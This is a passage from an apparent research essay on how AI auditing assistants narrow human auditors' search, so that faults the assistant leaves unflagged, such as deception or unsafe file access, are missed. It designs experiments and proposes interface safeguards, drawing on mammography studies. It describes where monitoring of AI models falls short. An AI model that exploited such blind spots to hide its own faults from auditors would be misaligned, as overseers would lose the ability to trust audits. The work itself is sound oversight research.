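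A narrower search doesn't always mean more missed faults. Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation* describes two eye-tracking experiments by Trafton Drew and colleagues. In both, people using computer-aided detection looked at a smaller part of the search area than people without it, but only in one did they miss significantly more of the targets it hadn't marked. A study of audits therefore needs to count missed faults, though logs of what auditors opened can help explain them.

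To measure when auditors stop, the study has to let them finish early without losing pay. It should measure their confidence only after they submit their reports, because asking earlier would give them ideas for their search. Each auditor could then estimate the chance that the model has each of a dozen kinds of fault, including the withheld one.

*MDEF-AI* uses the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence of safety, and predicts that it grows with trust in the system. If this happens in audits, assisted auditors will be more confident than unaided ones that a kind of fault the assistant didn't flag is absent, even when both groups searched for it equally hard. Those who trust the assistant most should show the largest difference.

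Some auditors could also think aloud as they work. In the British trial, Alberdi and colleagues observed readers citing the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall a woman. They found no evidence that readers had looked less carefully, and suggested that some had noticed an ambiguous feature and then dismissed it because the software had not marked it. From click logs alone, researchers could not tell an auditor who dismissed a feature for this reason from one who saw nothing suspicious. But talking may change how people search, so these sessions should not count towards the main result.

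### Analysing the results

A mixed-effects logistic model can estimate narrowing while allowing for differences between auditors, models and faults. Let *A* be 1 if the auditor has flags from the start and 0 if she is unaided. Let *F* be 1 if the coin toss selected the fault for flagging and 0 if it did not. The researchers toss the coin for unaided auditors too, although those auditors never see the result. Then

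log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁*A* + *β*₂*F* + *β*₃*AF* + auditor + model + fault

where *p* is the chance that the auditor finds the fault. The last three terms are random effects, which let some auditors be better than others and some models and faults be harder.

- *β*₁ is the effect of assistance on unflagged faults. Narrowing makes it negative.
- *β*₂ should be close to zero, because unaided auditors see no flags. A large value would suggest a mistake in the randomisation.
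- *β*₃ is the interaction between flags and assistance. It shows how much more assistance helps with flagged faults than with unflagged ones.

The interaction alone does not prove narrowing. Suppose unaided auditors find 60 per cent of all faults and assisted auditors find 90 per cent of the flagged ones. If assisted auditors still find 60 per cent of the unflagged faults, *β*₃ is 1.8 but *β*₁ is zero, so flags help and do no harm. If they find only 50 per cent, *β*₃ is 2.2 and *β*₁ is −0.4, which is narrowing.

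In the British trial, prompts coincided with 89 changes from a right decision to a wrong one and 73 from wrong to right on cancers that the software failed to mark correctly. On correctly marked cancers, 113 decisions changed from right to wrong and 147 from wrong to right. The two patterns differed significantly (p = 0.027), so it mattered whether the prompts were right. But a split of 89 to 73 could easily be chance, so these recall decisions alone do not establish that missing prompts did harm.

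Every reader in that trial saw every case with and without prompts, so Povyakalo and colleagues could separate decisions that the prompts improved from decisions that the prompts made worse. Auditors see each model only once, so an experiment on audits can estimate only the net effect. It can still test whether some auditors are more affected than others, by letting *β*₁ vary between them. The researchers should publish their analysis plan in advance, with *β*₁ as the main result, and report it as a difference in percentage points, which is easier to interpret than log-odds.

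### How many auditors the study needs

The required number of fault inspections depends mainly on the size of the effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from *p*₀ to *p*₁ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each arm needs about

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

inspections of unflagged faults, where *p̄* is the average of *p*₀ and *p*₁. This assumes that the inspections are independent, but an auditor who finds one fault is more likely to find another. If each auditor contributes *m* inspections to one arm and the correlation between them (the intraclass correlation) is *ρ*, the number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With six inspections and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5.

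| Fall in detection of unflagged faults | Inspections per arm, if independent | Inspections per arm, at six per auditor | Auditors per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% to 39% | 37 | 56 | 10 |
| 60% to 50% | about 390 | about 580 | 97 |
| 60% to 55.3% | about 1,730 | about 2,600 | about 430 |

The fall in the first row matches the 32 points that Taib and colleagues found, and the fall in the last row matches the 4.7 points from the British trial. If each audit takes a day and yields one inspection of an unflagged fault, a two-arm study would need 120 auditor-days to detect the larger fall. Detecting a ten-point fall would require 1,164 auditor-days, or about five years of one person's work. Detecting a fall as small as the British trial's is probably impractical with expert auditors.

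Planning for the largest effect would be risky, because it comes from a pilot study of ten readers, and small studies that find large effects often overestimate them. But 20 auditors would be enough for a first experiment that could rule out the most serious narrowing.

The study needs fewer auditors if each one examines three models unaided and three with flags, because her skill then affects both conditions equally. With the same correlation, about 117 auditors could detect the ten-point fall, instead of 194 in separate groups. The reduction is smaller if auditors differ in how they react to flags, as the three radiologists tested by Matsumoto and colleagues did. Adding auditors cannot make up for planting too few faults, since a result from four faults may not apply to a fifth.

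### Faults that nobody planted

Auditors will also report real faults that nobody planted. A separate team can confirm them by reproducing the behaviour, but nobody knows how many others remain. Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, can estimate the total from the overlap between two auditors' findings.

Biologists catch and tag *n*₁ animals, release them and later catch *n*₂, of which *m* have tags. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, the share of tagged animals in the second catch should roughly equal the share of the whole population caught the first time. The estimated population is therefore

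*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Eick and colleagues applied this to software inspection by treating each inspector's findings as a catch, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). If one auditor finds 12 faults, another finds 10 and they share 8, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14 different faults, so about one remains. Chapman's version, which corrects for small numbers, gives (13 × 11 / 9) − 1, or 14.9.

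This works only if the two auditors search independently. Suppose both used the same assistant and the model has 30 faults, 10 of them flagged. The first auditor finds 9 flagged faults and 3 others, and the second finds 8 flagged faults and 2 others. All 8 faults found by both are flagged. The estimate is again 15, half the true number, because the flags led both auditors to the same faults. Applied to only the unflagged findings, Chapman's version gives an estimate of 11 unflagged faults. That is closer to the true 20, but with no shared findings it is little more than a guess.

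Researchers cannot detect this problem from the numbers alone. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many of AI agents' actions were missing from their logs. When the estimate relied on two logs that lost records during the same outages, its 95 per cent interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the final state of the agents' environment, raised that to 269 runs. This suggests pairing an AI-assisted auditor with an unaided one.

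Several other errors can affect the estimate:

- Some faults are easier for everyone to find, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.
- Faults that nobody can find, such as the seven omissions in Litvak's test, do not enter the estimate at all.
- If the judges treat two different faults as the same one, they create false overlap.
- If the auditors divide the work between them, they find fewer faults in common and the estimate is too high.

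The researchers can check the method against the planted faults. They know how many there are, so they can estimate that number from pairs of auditors in each arm and measure how far the estimate falls short when both auditors saw the same flags.

### Rare faults and realistic conditions

A study needs many faults to produce enough data, but faults are rarer in real audits, and people search differently when they expect to find little. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows how large this difference can be. In normal screening, radiologists had detected 61 per cent of a set of cancers and correctly passed 98 per cent of healthy women. When radiologists judged the same images in a study where half the women had cancer, they detected 81 per cent of the cancers but correctly passed only 67 per cent of the healthy women.

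With AI support, sensitivity in that study fell to 75 per cent and specificity rose to 86 per cent. These figures imply that the radiologists' ability to tell cancers from healthy cases (*d′*) rose from 1.33 to 1.75, and their threshold for reporting a cancer (*c*) rose from −0.22 to 0.20. They missed more cancers because they had become more reluctant to report one, even though their judgement had improved overall. An audit study that included only faulty models would show the missed faults but could not detect such an improvement.

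The study could also test whether flags do more harm when faults are rare. Half of the auditors would receive mostly faulty models and the other half mostly sound ones. If they do, *p*₀ − *p*₁ will be larger in the second group. Sessions with sound models add no data on missed faults, so if only one model in four has a fault, the study needs four times as many sessions as it would if every model had one.

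Companies could reduce the cost by inserting models with planted faults into their auditors' normal work, much as Evans and colleagues added known cancers to a hospital's screening service. Auditors would agree to this in advance without knowing which models were tests. They would work with their usual colleagues, deadlines and sense of responsibility, which a laboratory study cannot easily reproduce. But a company that audits only a few models a year would take a long time to gather enough data, and would have to keep the tests from delaying a real release.

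Naturally occurring faults would be less artificial than planted ones. Karvonen and colleagues' CHIVE system finds unexpected behaviours for about one or two dollars per complete investigation, and researchers could use the more serious ones as known faults. Many would be too minor to use, such as misjudging the range of a random-number function.

### AI auditors as stand-ins

An AI auditor can repeat an audit, so researchers can measure its success rate as precisely as they like. Sheshadri and colleagues used 16 runs for each target model and tool. With that many runs, the standard error of a 50 per cent success rate is 12.5 percentage points, which is too large to measure moderate narrowing on a single fault. With 400 runs per arm, it is 2.5 points, and the standard error of the difference between two arms is 3.5 points.

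AI auditors are well suited to piloting a study with people. They can show which faults are neither too easy nor too hard, whether an altered report still reveals a withheld flag, and which arms are likely to differ most. They could also test many assistants, fault types and levels of coverage, so the human study could focus on a few.

A study with AI auditors should use models from several developers and treat each model as one auditor in the analysis. Running one model a thousand times measures its habits precisely but is in some ways like testing one person a thousand times. Litvak's AI reviewers caught between 30 and 71 of the 100 errors and only partly agreed on which ones. The auditor and assistant should also be different models, since the same model might miss the same faults in both roles.

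Even a varied group of AI auditors may not respond to flags as people do. AI auditors do not get tired or worry about their reputation, and instructions may affect them more strongly. Researchers could check this by giving human and AI auditors the same models and reports and comparing *p*₀ − *p*₁ for each fault. If the results agree, researchers could use AI auditors to look for effects too small to measure in people. If they disagree, the AI results would still matter for audits in which an AI investigator reads another system's flags before any person does.

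## Interface choices that could reduce narrowing

Experiments on mammogram reading suggest several changes to an assistant's interface that might help auditors find unflagged faults, but nobody appears to have tested any of them in a model audit. The most promising change is to let auditors search before they see any flags, but the main evidence for it comes from 20 students. Searching first helped them only when the software had marked the wrong place, not when it had marked nothing.

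Few of these experiments measured narrowing directly, because they seldom compared how often people found unmarked cancers with and without the software.

| Choice | Who took part in the main tests | Comparison with unaided search |
|---|---|---|
| Flags after a first search | 20 students | No |
| Flags on request | Groups of 9 and 12 readers, including 13 radiologists | Yes, but for all cancers together |
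| Wording of messages | 152 students | No |
| A score for each image | 43 people without medical expertise | No |
| A threshold that gives fewer false flags | 7 radiologists | Yes, for unmarked areas |
| Explanations | 6 radiologists in one study, 92 in another | Only for overall accuracy, in the smaller study |
| A display of what the assistant did not examine, random samples, planted tests, a second assistant, an unaided auditor | Nobody, in audits | Inference only |

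### Flags after a first search

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, had students search 1,000 mammograms in each of two sessions. One image in ten contained a cancer. In one session, any prompts were visible from the start. In the other, the students first decided whether there was a cancer, then saw any prompts and decided again. They missed 29 per cent of the cancers with early prompts and 21 per cent with late ones, and gave about the same number of false alarms in both sessions.

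The whole gain came from images where the prompt was in the wrong place. On cancers with no prompt, the order made no significant difference. On correctly prompted cancers, late prompts raised the miss rate from 6 to 11 per cent, perhaps because students were reluctant to abandon their first answer.

If the assistant flags several things but misses a fault, the audit resembles the images with a misplaced prompt, because the flags give the auditor something else to look at. A report with no flags is more like the images without a prompt. Searching before seeing the report may therefore keep auditors from being distracted by flags, but not from being falsely reassured when there are none.

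It is unclear why late prompts helped. Kunar suggests that a misplaced prompt made students think they had missed something. Their second look took about half a second, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first, so they did not search again thoroughly. But they did not give more false alarms on healthy images with a prompt, which suggests that they were not just trusting the prompts more. They may instead have found the cancer before the prompt could distract them. The students answered only yes or no, so some may have said yes because of the wrong spot.

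The benefit also depends on what share of faults the assistant flags. If searching first lowers detection of flagged faults by 5 percentage points, and the assistant flags 80 per cent of faults, detection of unflagged faults must rise by 20 points to make up for it. If the assistant flags 95 per cent, it must rise by 95 points.

People may also search less carefully when they know help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people who expected prompts covered less of the image in their first search than people who had no software. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed wrong ratings almost as often when they saw them late as when they saw them early. Pesapane still recommends forming a view first, as the easiest protection against being swayed by the AI's answer.

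An audit tool could hide the assistant's flags until the auditor has submitted a first list of suspicions and a record of where she looked. In a week-long audit, she might spend the first day on this initial search. The list should count as part of the audit's result, so that she has a reason to take the search seriously.

### Flags on request

An assistant could also keep its flags hidden until the auditor asks about a particular transcript or feature. Samulski and colleagues (2010), in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, tested this approach with four radiologists and five other trained readers. When a reader clicked on a suspicious spot, the software showed any mark and score it had for that spot and kept marks elsewhere hidden.

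The 120 cases included 40 cancers that the original screening had missed. With the software, readers' average sensitivity, measured at false-alarm rates of up to 10 per cent, rose from 25.1 to 34.8 per cent. They took no longer per case. Most of the gain came from readers who were not radiologists, whose sensitivity rose from 25.2 to 39.2 per cent. The radiologists' sensitivity rose from 24.9 to 29.3 per cent, though one of the four did worse with the software.

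Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, compared marks shown on request with ordinary prompts. Nine radiologists and three residents read 200 cases both ways. Their score for locating cancers at low false-alarm rates was 0.57 unaided and 0.62 with marks on request, while ordinary prompts made no difference. But the unaided score came from the session with ordinary prompts, before the readers switched them on. If readers searched less carefully because they knew prompts were coming, the unaided score was too low and the gain from marks on request is overstated.

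Not every experiment found a gain. *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020) tested non-experts looking for small clusters of specks in artificial images. Participants found 67.3 per cent of the clusters unaided and 65.7 per cent when they could request the software's marks, a difference that could easily be chance. The software could mark 36 of the 40 clusters, but the median participant clicked on only 15 of those.

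The main weakness of showing flags only on request is that a correct flag doesn't help if nobody asks to see it. In the study by Samulski and colleagues, readers on average neither clicked on nor reported 5 of the 41 places where the software had correctly detected a cancer. When Kunar let students decide after each image whether to see the prompts, they chose to see them only 34 per cent of the time. They asked about as often when there was no cancer as when there was one, so they were not good at judging when they needed help. They missed 32 per cent of the cancers, compared with 26 per cent when the prompts appeared automatically, but they also gave fewer false alarms (17 per cent compared with 30 per cent).

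Showing flags only on request would probably help auditors less than it helps radiologists. Samulski and colleagues argue that radiologists often see a cancer but misjudge it, so a second opinion about that spot can help. An auditor, however, may never open the transcript that contains the fault, and so would not know to ask about it. A tool could give the assistant's opinion only on request during the first search and then reveal all the remaining flags.

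An interface could also hide the assistant's opinion from the auditor altogether. Samulski and colleagues averaged each reader's own score for a finding with the software's score for the same place. Radiologists' sensitivity was 32.7 per cent with this method and 29.3 per cent when they consulted the software themselves, but across all nine readers the two methods did not differ significantly. An audit team could similarly collect the auditor's and the assistant's ratings of each transcript separately and combine them afterwards, which would keep the assistant from influencing the auditor's judgement of that transcript.

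### Wording and scores

In Patterson and Kunar's study, students missed the fewest cancers when the software showed a definite message, "Cancer Present", only on images it flagged as suspicious. False alarms did not differ between the four versions of the message. This suggests that an audit tool should report suspected faults plainly and omit statements such as "no problems found".

A vaguer message, "Cancer Likely", reduced the gap in missed cancers between images with and without a positive message. Such a gap can shrink because narrowing has decreased or because the message helps less. In one of the two groups that saw this wording, students missed more cancers on images with the message than on images without it, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain. A designer who looked only at the gap might choose the version that leaves people worse off overall.

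Numerical scores raise a similar problem. Du-Crow and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a mark if it had a high confidence score, whether or not the mark was right. In a second experiment, they added a score from 1 to 10 for the whole image. Participants spent over 10 per cent longer on images that scored above 5, and over 5 per cent less time on images that scored below 4. Their sensitivity did not change significantly, but too few low-scoring images contained a target to show whether participants missed more targets in those images.

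An audit tool that gives each transcript a risk score would probably also shift auditors' time toward the high-scoring transcripts. This is useful if the scores are accurate for every kind of fault, but if they are accurate only for familiar kinds, the tool will steer auditors away from the transcripts where they are most needed. Separate scores for deception, unsafe file access and other kinds of fault would make this problem easier to notice, especially if the tool left a score blank when the assistant had not been validated for that kind of fault.

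Some developers are trying to show users how far they can trust each AI reading. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammogram system that does this. The system had a sensitivity of 93 per cent and a negative predictive value of 94.6 per cent, meaning that about one in 19 of the cases it cleared had cancer. These figures don't measure whether people search more carefully when they see that a reading is unreliable.

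General warnings may not be enough. Patterson and Kunar cite an experiment in which people relied less on the software when researchers described it as more fallible. But in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) showed some radiologists a video about the pitfalls of medical AI before they read mammograms. These radiologists' errors did not differ significantly from those of radiologists who saw other videos or none. Telling an auditor that the assistant flags 80 per cent of known deception faults but only 10 per cent of unsafe file access might work better than a general warning, because she could act on it.

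### The threshold for raising a flag

Every assistant needs a threshold for how suspicious something must be before it raises a flag. A lower threshold increases coverage but adds false flags. Taib and colleagues conclude that developers should set thresholds with automation bias in mind, because readers did worse on cancers the AI had missed. A lower threshold would reduce the number of such misses, but the added false flags can also do harm. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, false marks made radiologists miss more in unmarked areas.

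False flags harm an audit partly by taking up the auditor's time. Suppose a model has ten faults and an auditor has 40 hours. Checking a flag takes half an hour, and she recognises every correct flag. Each hour of open search adds 1.5 percentage points to her chance of finding any given unflagged fault.

| | No assistant | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags to check | 0 | 20 | 70 |
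| Faults flagged | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Hours left for open search | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| Chance of finding each unflagged fault | 60% | 45% | 7.5% |
| Faults found on average | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.2 |

The average number of faults found is almost the same with either threshold, but narrowing is 15 points with the high threshold and 52.5 points with the low one. A company that compared only the averages would miss this difference. If the unflagged faults are likely to be the more serious ones, the high threshold is much safer.

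A simple way to limit the harm is to reserve a fixed part of the audit for open search, however many flags there are. The tool would show the most suspicious items first and stop when the time for checking flags ran out, so some correct flags would go unchecked. Showing flags only on request avoids part of this trade-off. The auditor would see false flags only on items she asks about, so the tool could use a lower threshold for flagging.

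### Explanations

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations stop people from following wrong advice. In the last session of the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, the six radiologists saw the AI's ratings, some secretly altered, with saliency maps, which highlight the areas that most influenced the AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the maps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed the altered ratings, from 36.1 to 17.8 per cent when they saw the rating first and from 33.9 to 17.2 per cent when they saw it second.

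The same report's headline about AI making errors "more persuasive" draws on Pesapane's general remark about confident algorithms, not on a finding about the maps, so it only appears to contradict this result. In a separate opinion column, Pesapane does warn that a saliency map can make a wrong assessment more convincing. His study found the opposite on average, though radiologists still followed more than one in six of the altered ratings.

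The true effect may be smaller than a halving. After statistical adjustment, the maps multiplied the odds of following a wrong rating by 0.56 when the rating came first. That would lower the original 36.1 per cent to about 24 per cent, not 17.8. The session with maps also always came last, when the readers had seen the cases twice and may have noticed that the AI was often wrong. And the maps presumably came from the original AI, so they may have contradicted the altered ratings and made the errors easier to notice. When an AI makes a real mistake, its map is more likely to match the wrong rating.

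Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no such benefit. They randomly assigned radiologists to see AI suggestions alone, with a heat map, or with a heat map and a chart of what had influenced each suggestion. The three groups did not differ significantly in their errors. In this experiment and the one with the videos combined, the radiologists were right 78 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 28 per cent when it was wrong. They opened the heat map in 83 per cent of the cases where they could, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9 per cent. The two experiments divided 92 radiologists among seven groups, about 13 in each, and could have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

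Other work also gives little reason to expect explanations to solve the problem. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several kinds of explanation in a simulated radiology task and a board-style game. The explanations did not reduce over-reliance on the computer and sometimes increased it, although people finished sooner and were often more accurate overall. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* reports that physicians spent less time considering AI advice when it came with an explanation of the individual image than when it came with one of how the AI works in general. With the image-specific explanation, they were more accurate when the advice was right (92.8 against 85.3 per cent) but slightly less accurate when it was wrong (23.6 against 26.1 per cent). Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation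 bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and noted that research on automation bias in modern AI workplaces is still limited.

The results may be mixed because some explanations make advice much easier to check than others do. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. How much they relied on it depended on the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. People have little reason to check an explanation if checking it takes as much effort as doing the task themselves. This suggests that an audit tool would do better to link each flag to the exact lines of the transcript behind it, with a button to rerun the test, than to give a long account of the assistant's reasoning.

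Even an ideal explanation of this kind would mainly prevent commission errors. It comes with a flag, so it can't point an auditor to a fault the assistant didn't flag. It might free up time for open search by helping her dismiss false flags sooner, but a detailed explanation could also keep her attention on the flags longer.

### Showing what the assistant did not examine

A tool could show the auditor which areas the assistant never examined. In the coding helper example, the tool might show that no test gave the model access to a password file, that the assistant read activations from only two layers, and that the assistant dropped three hypotheses before testing them.

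This can change what the auditor should do. In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, further checking was not worthwhile without a flag, but only for faults the assistant could detect. If it never tested for unsafe file access, the auditor should search for that fault as if she had no assistant.

The display could backfire by making the examined areas look safe, much as explicit all-clears increased reliance among the students Patterson and Kunar tested. Listing the gaps may therefore be better than putting a green tick beside everything the assistant has covered. The list will still be incomplete, because developers cannot include a kind of test nobody has thought of.

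### Random samples and planted tests

Auditors can estimate how much the assistant missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged material. Suppose a target model has produced 10,000 transcripts. The assistant flags 500, and the auditor confirms that 100 of these contain a fault. She then reads 300 of the 9,500 unflagged transcripts and finds a fault in three, or 1 per cent. That suggests about 95 of the unflagged transcripts are faulty, so the assistant has flagged only about half of the faulty transcripts.

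The estimate is rough. With three faulty transcripts out of 300, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 per cent, which puts the share that the assistant flagged between 27 and 84 per cent. If the auditor finds no faults in *n* transcripts and would notice a fault with probability *d*, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below

3 / (*nd*)

For 300 transcripts and a *d* of 0.6, that is 1.7 per cent. Reviewing the transcripts at two minutes each takes ten hours. If an agent's transcripts run to millions of tokens, auditors would have to sample passages instead, and could miss faults visible only across a whole transcript.

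The auditor may also read the sample carelessly if she knows that the assistant flagged none of it. The tool could mix flagged and unflagged transcripts and show her which were flagged only after she has judged each one, so that she can't treat a missing flag as evidence that a transcript is sound. However, she would also have to judge the flagged transcripts without help at first, which may take longer.

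A company could estimate *d* by adding test items to real work. Airports do this through threat image projection, in which software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test. In an audit, colleagues could insert transcripts edited to contain a known fault and keep the assistant from flagging them. If an auditor catches 12 of 20, her sensitivity to such faults is about 60 per cent, though with so few tests it could be from 36 to 81 per cent.

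Planted tests might also make auditors more alert. If three in 1,000 unflagged transcripts contain a real fault, adding 30 planted ones raises the share with a fault from 0.3 to about 3 per cent. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so auditors might find more of the real faults, but they might also raise more false alarms.

These tests work only if the planted faults resemble real ones. An auditor who learns to recognise edited transcripts could score well and still miss the real faults. The tests also measure how well she reads transcripts but not how well she questions the target model. Whoever plants the transcripts must keep a secure list of them and remove them before anyone decides whether to release the model. Kunar notes that when Evans and colleagues added known cancers to a hospital's normal work, readers missed 30 per cent of them, so auditors should expect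 to miss some planted faults.

A record of disagreements is an easier source of information. Pesapane advises radiologists to write one line whenever they overrule the AI or it overrules them, so that after a year they know where it fails in their own department. Auditors could likewise record every fault they find that the assistant didn't flag. The record would be biased because it would leave out faults that both the auditor and the assistant missed, but random samples and planted tests can partly fill that gap.

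### A second assistant or an unaided auditor

A second assistant can raise coverage if it tends to miss different faults from the first. Two assistants that each flag 60 per cent of faults would together flag 84 per cent if their misses were independent, but only 72 per cent if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. The second assistant should therefore use a different method, such as automated test conversations if the first reads activations, and preferably a different underlying model.

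Even quite different assistants may share blind spots, as Litvak's AI reviewers did when they all missed the same seven omissions. An auditor may also be more reassured by two assistants flagging nothing than by one flagging nothing, which would make narrowing worse on the faults that both miss. Two assistants also produce more flags to check. The tool could prioritize places that only one has flagged, since these show what the other tends to miss, but flags from both are more likely to be right.

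Having one auditor work without the assistant avoids these problems, because she never sees its flags. The table uses the earlier hypothetical comparison of 200 auditors to show how often at least one member of a pair would find each fault if the two work independently.

| Fault | Two assisted auditors | Two unaided auditors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (flagged) | 99% | 84% | 96% |
| B (flagged) | 96% | 51% | 86% |
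| C (unflagged) | 36% | 75% | 60% |
| D (unflagged) | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Faults found on average | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.61 |

In this example, the mixed pair finds the most faults overall. Compared with two assisted auditors, it is slightly less likely to find A and B but much more likely to find C. It does no better on D, which is hard to find with or without flags. The mixed pair's advantage depends on the invented figures. If flags caused no narrowing and helped auditors find the faults they pointed to, two assisted auditors would always do at least as well as a mixed pair.

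The two auditors also need to work separately until both have submitted their findings, or the unaided one will learn about the flags from her colleague. Kunar cites earlier experiments in which two people examined the same mammograms for rare cancers. They were less reluctant than usual to report a rare target when they worked in separate rooms, but better at telling cancers from healthy tissue when they worked in the same room. Discussing the findings after two separate searches might bring both benefits.

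An audit team of two can adopt this arrangement without hiring anyone, and its members can take turns searching without the assistant so that both stay in practice. Comparing the two lists over many audits would also show which kinds of fault people find more often unaided.
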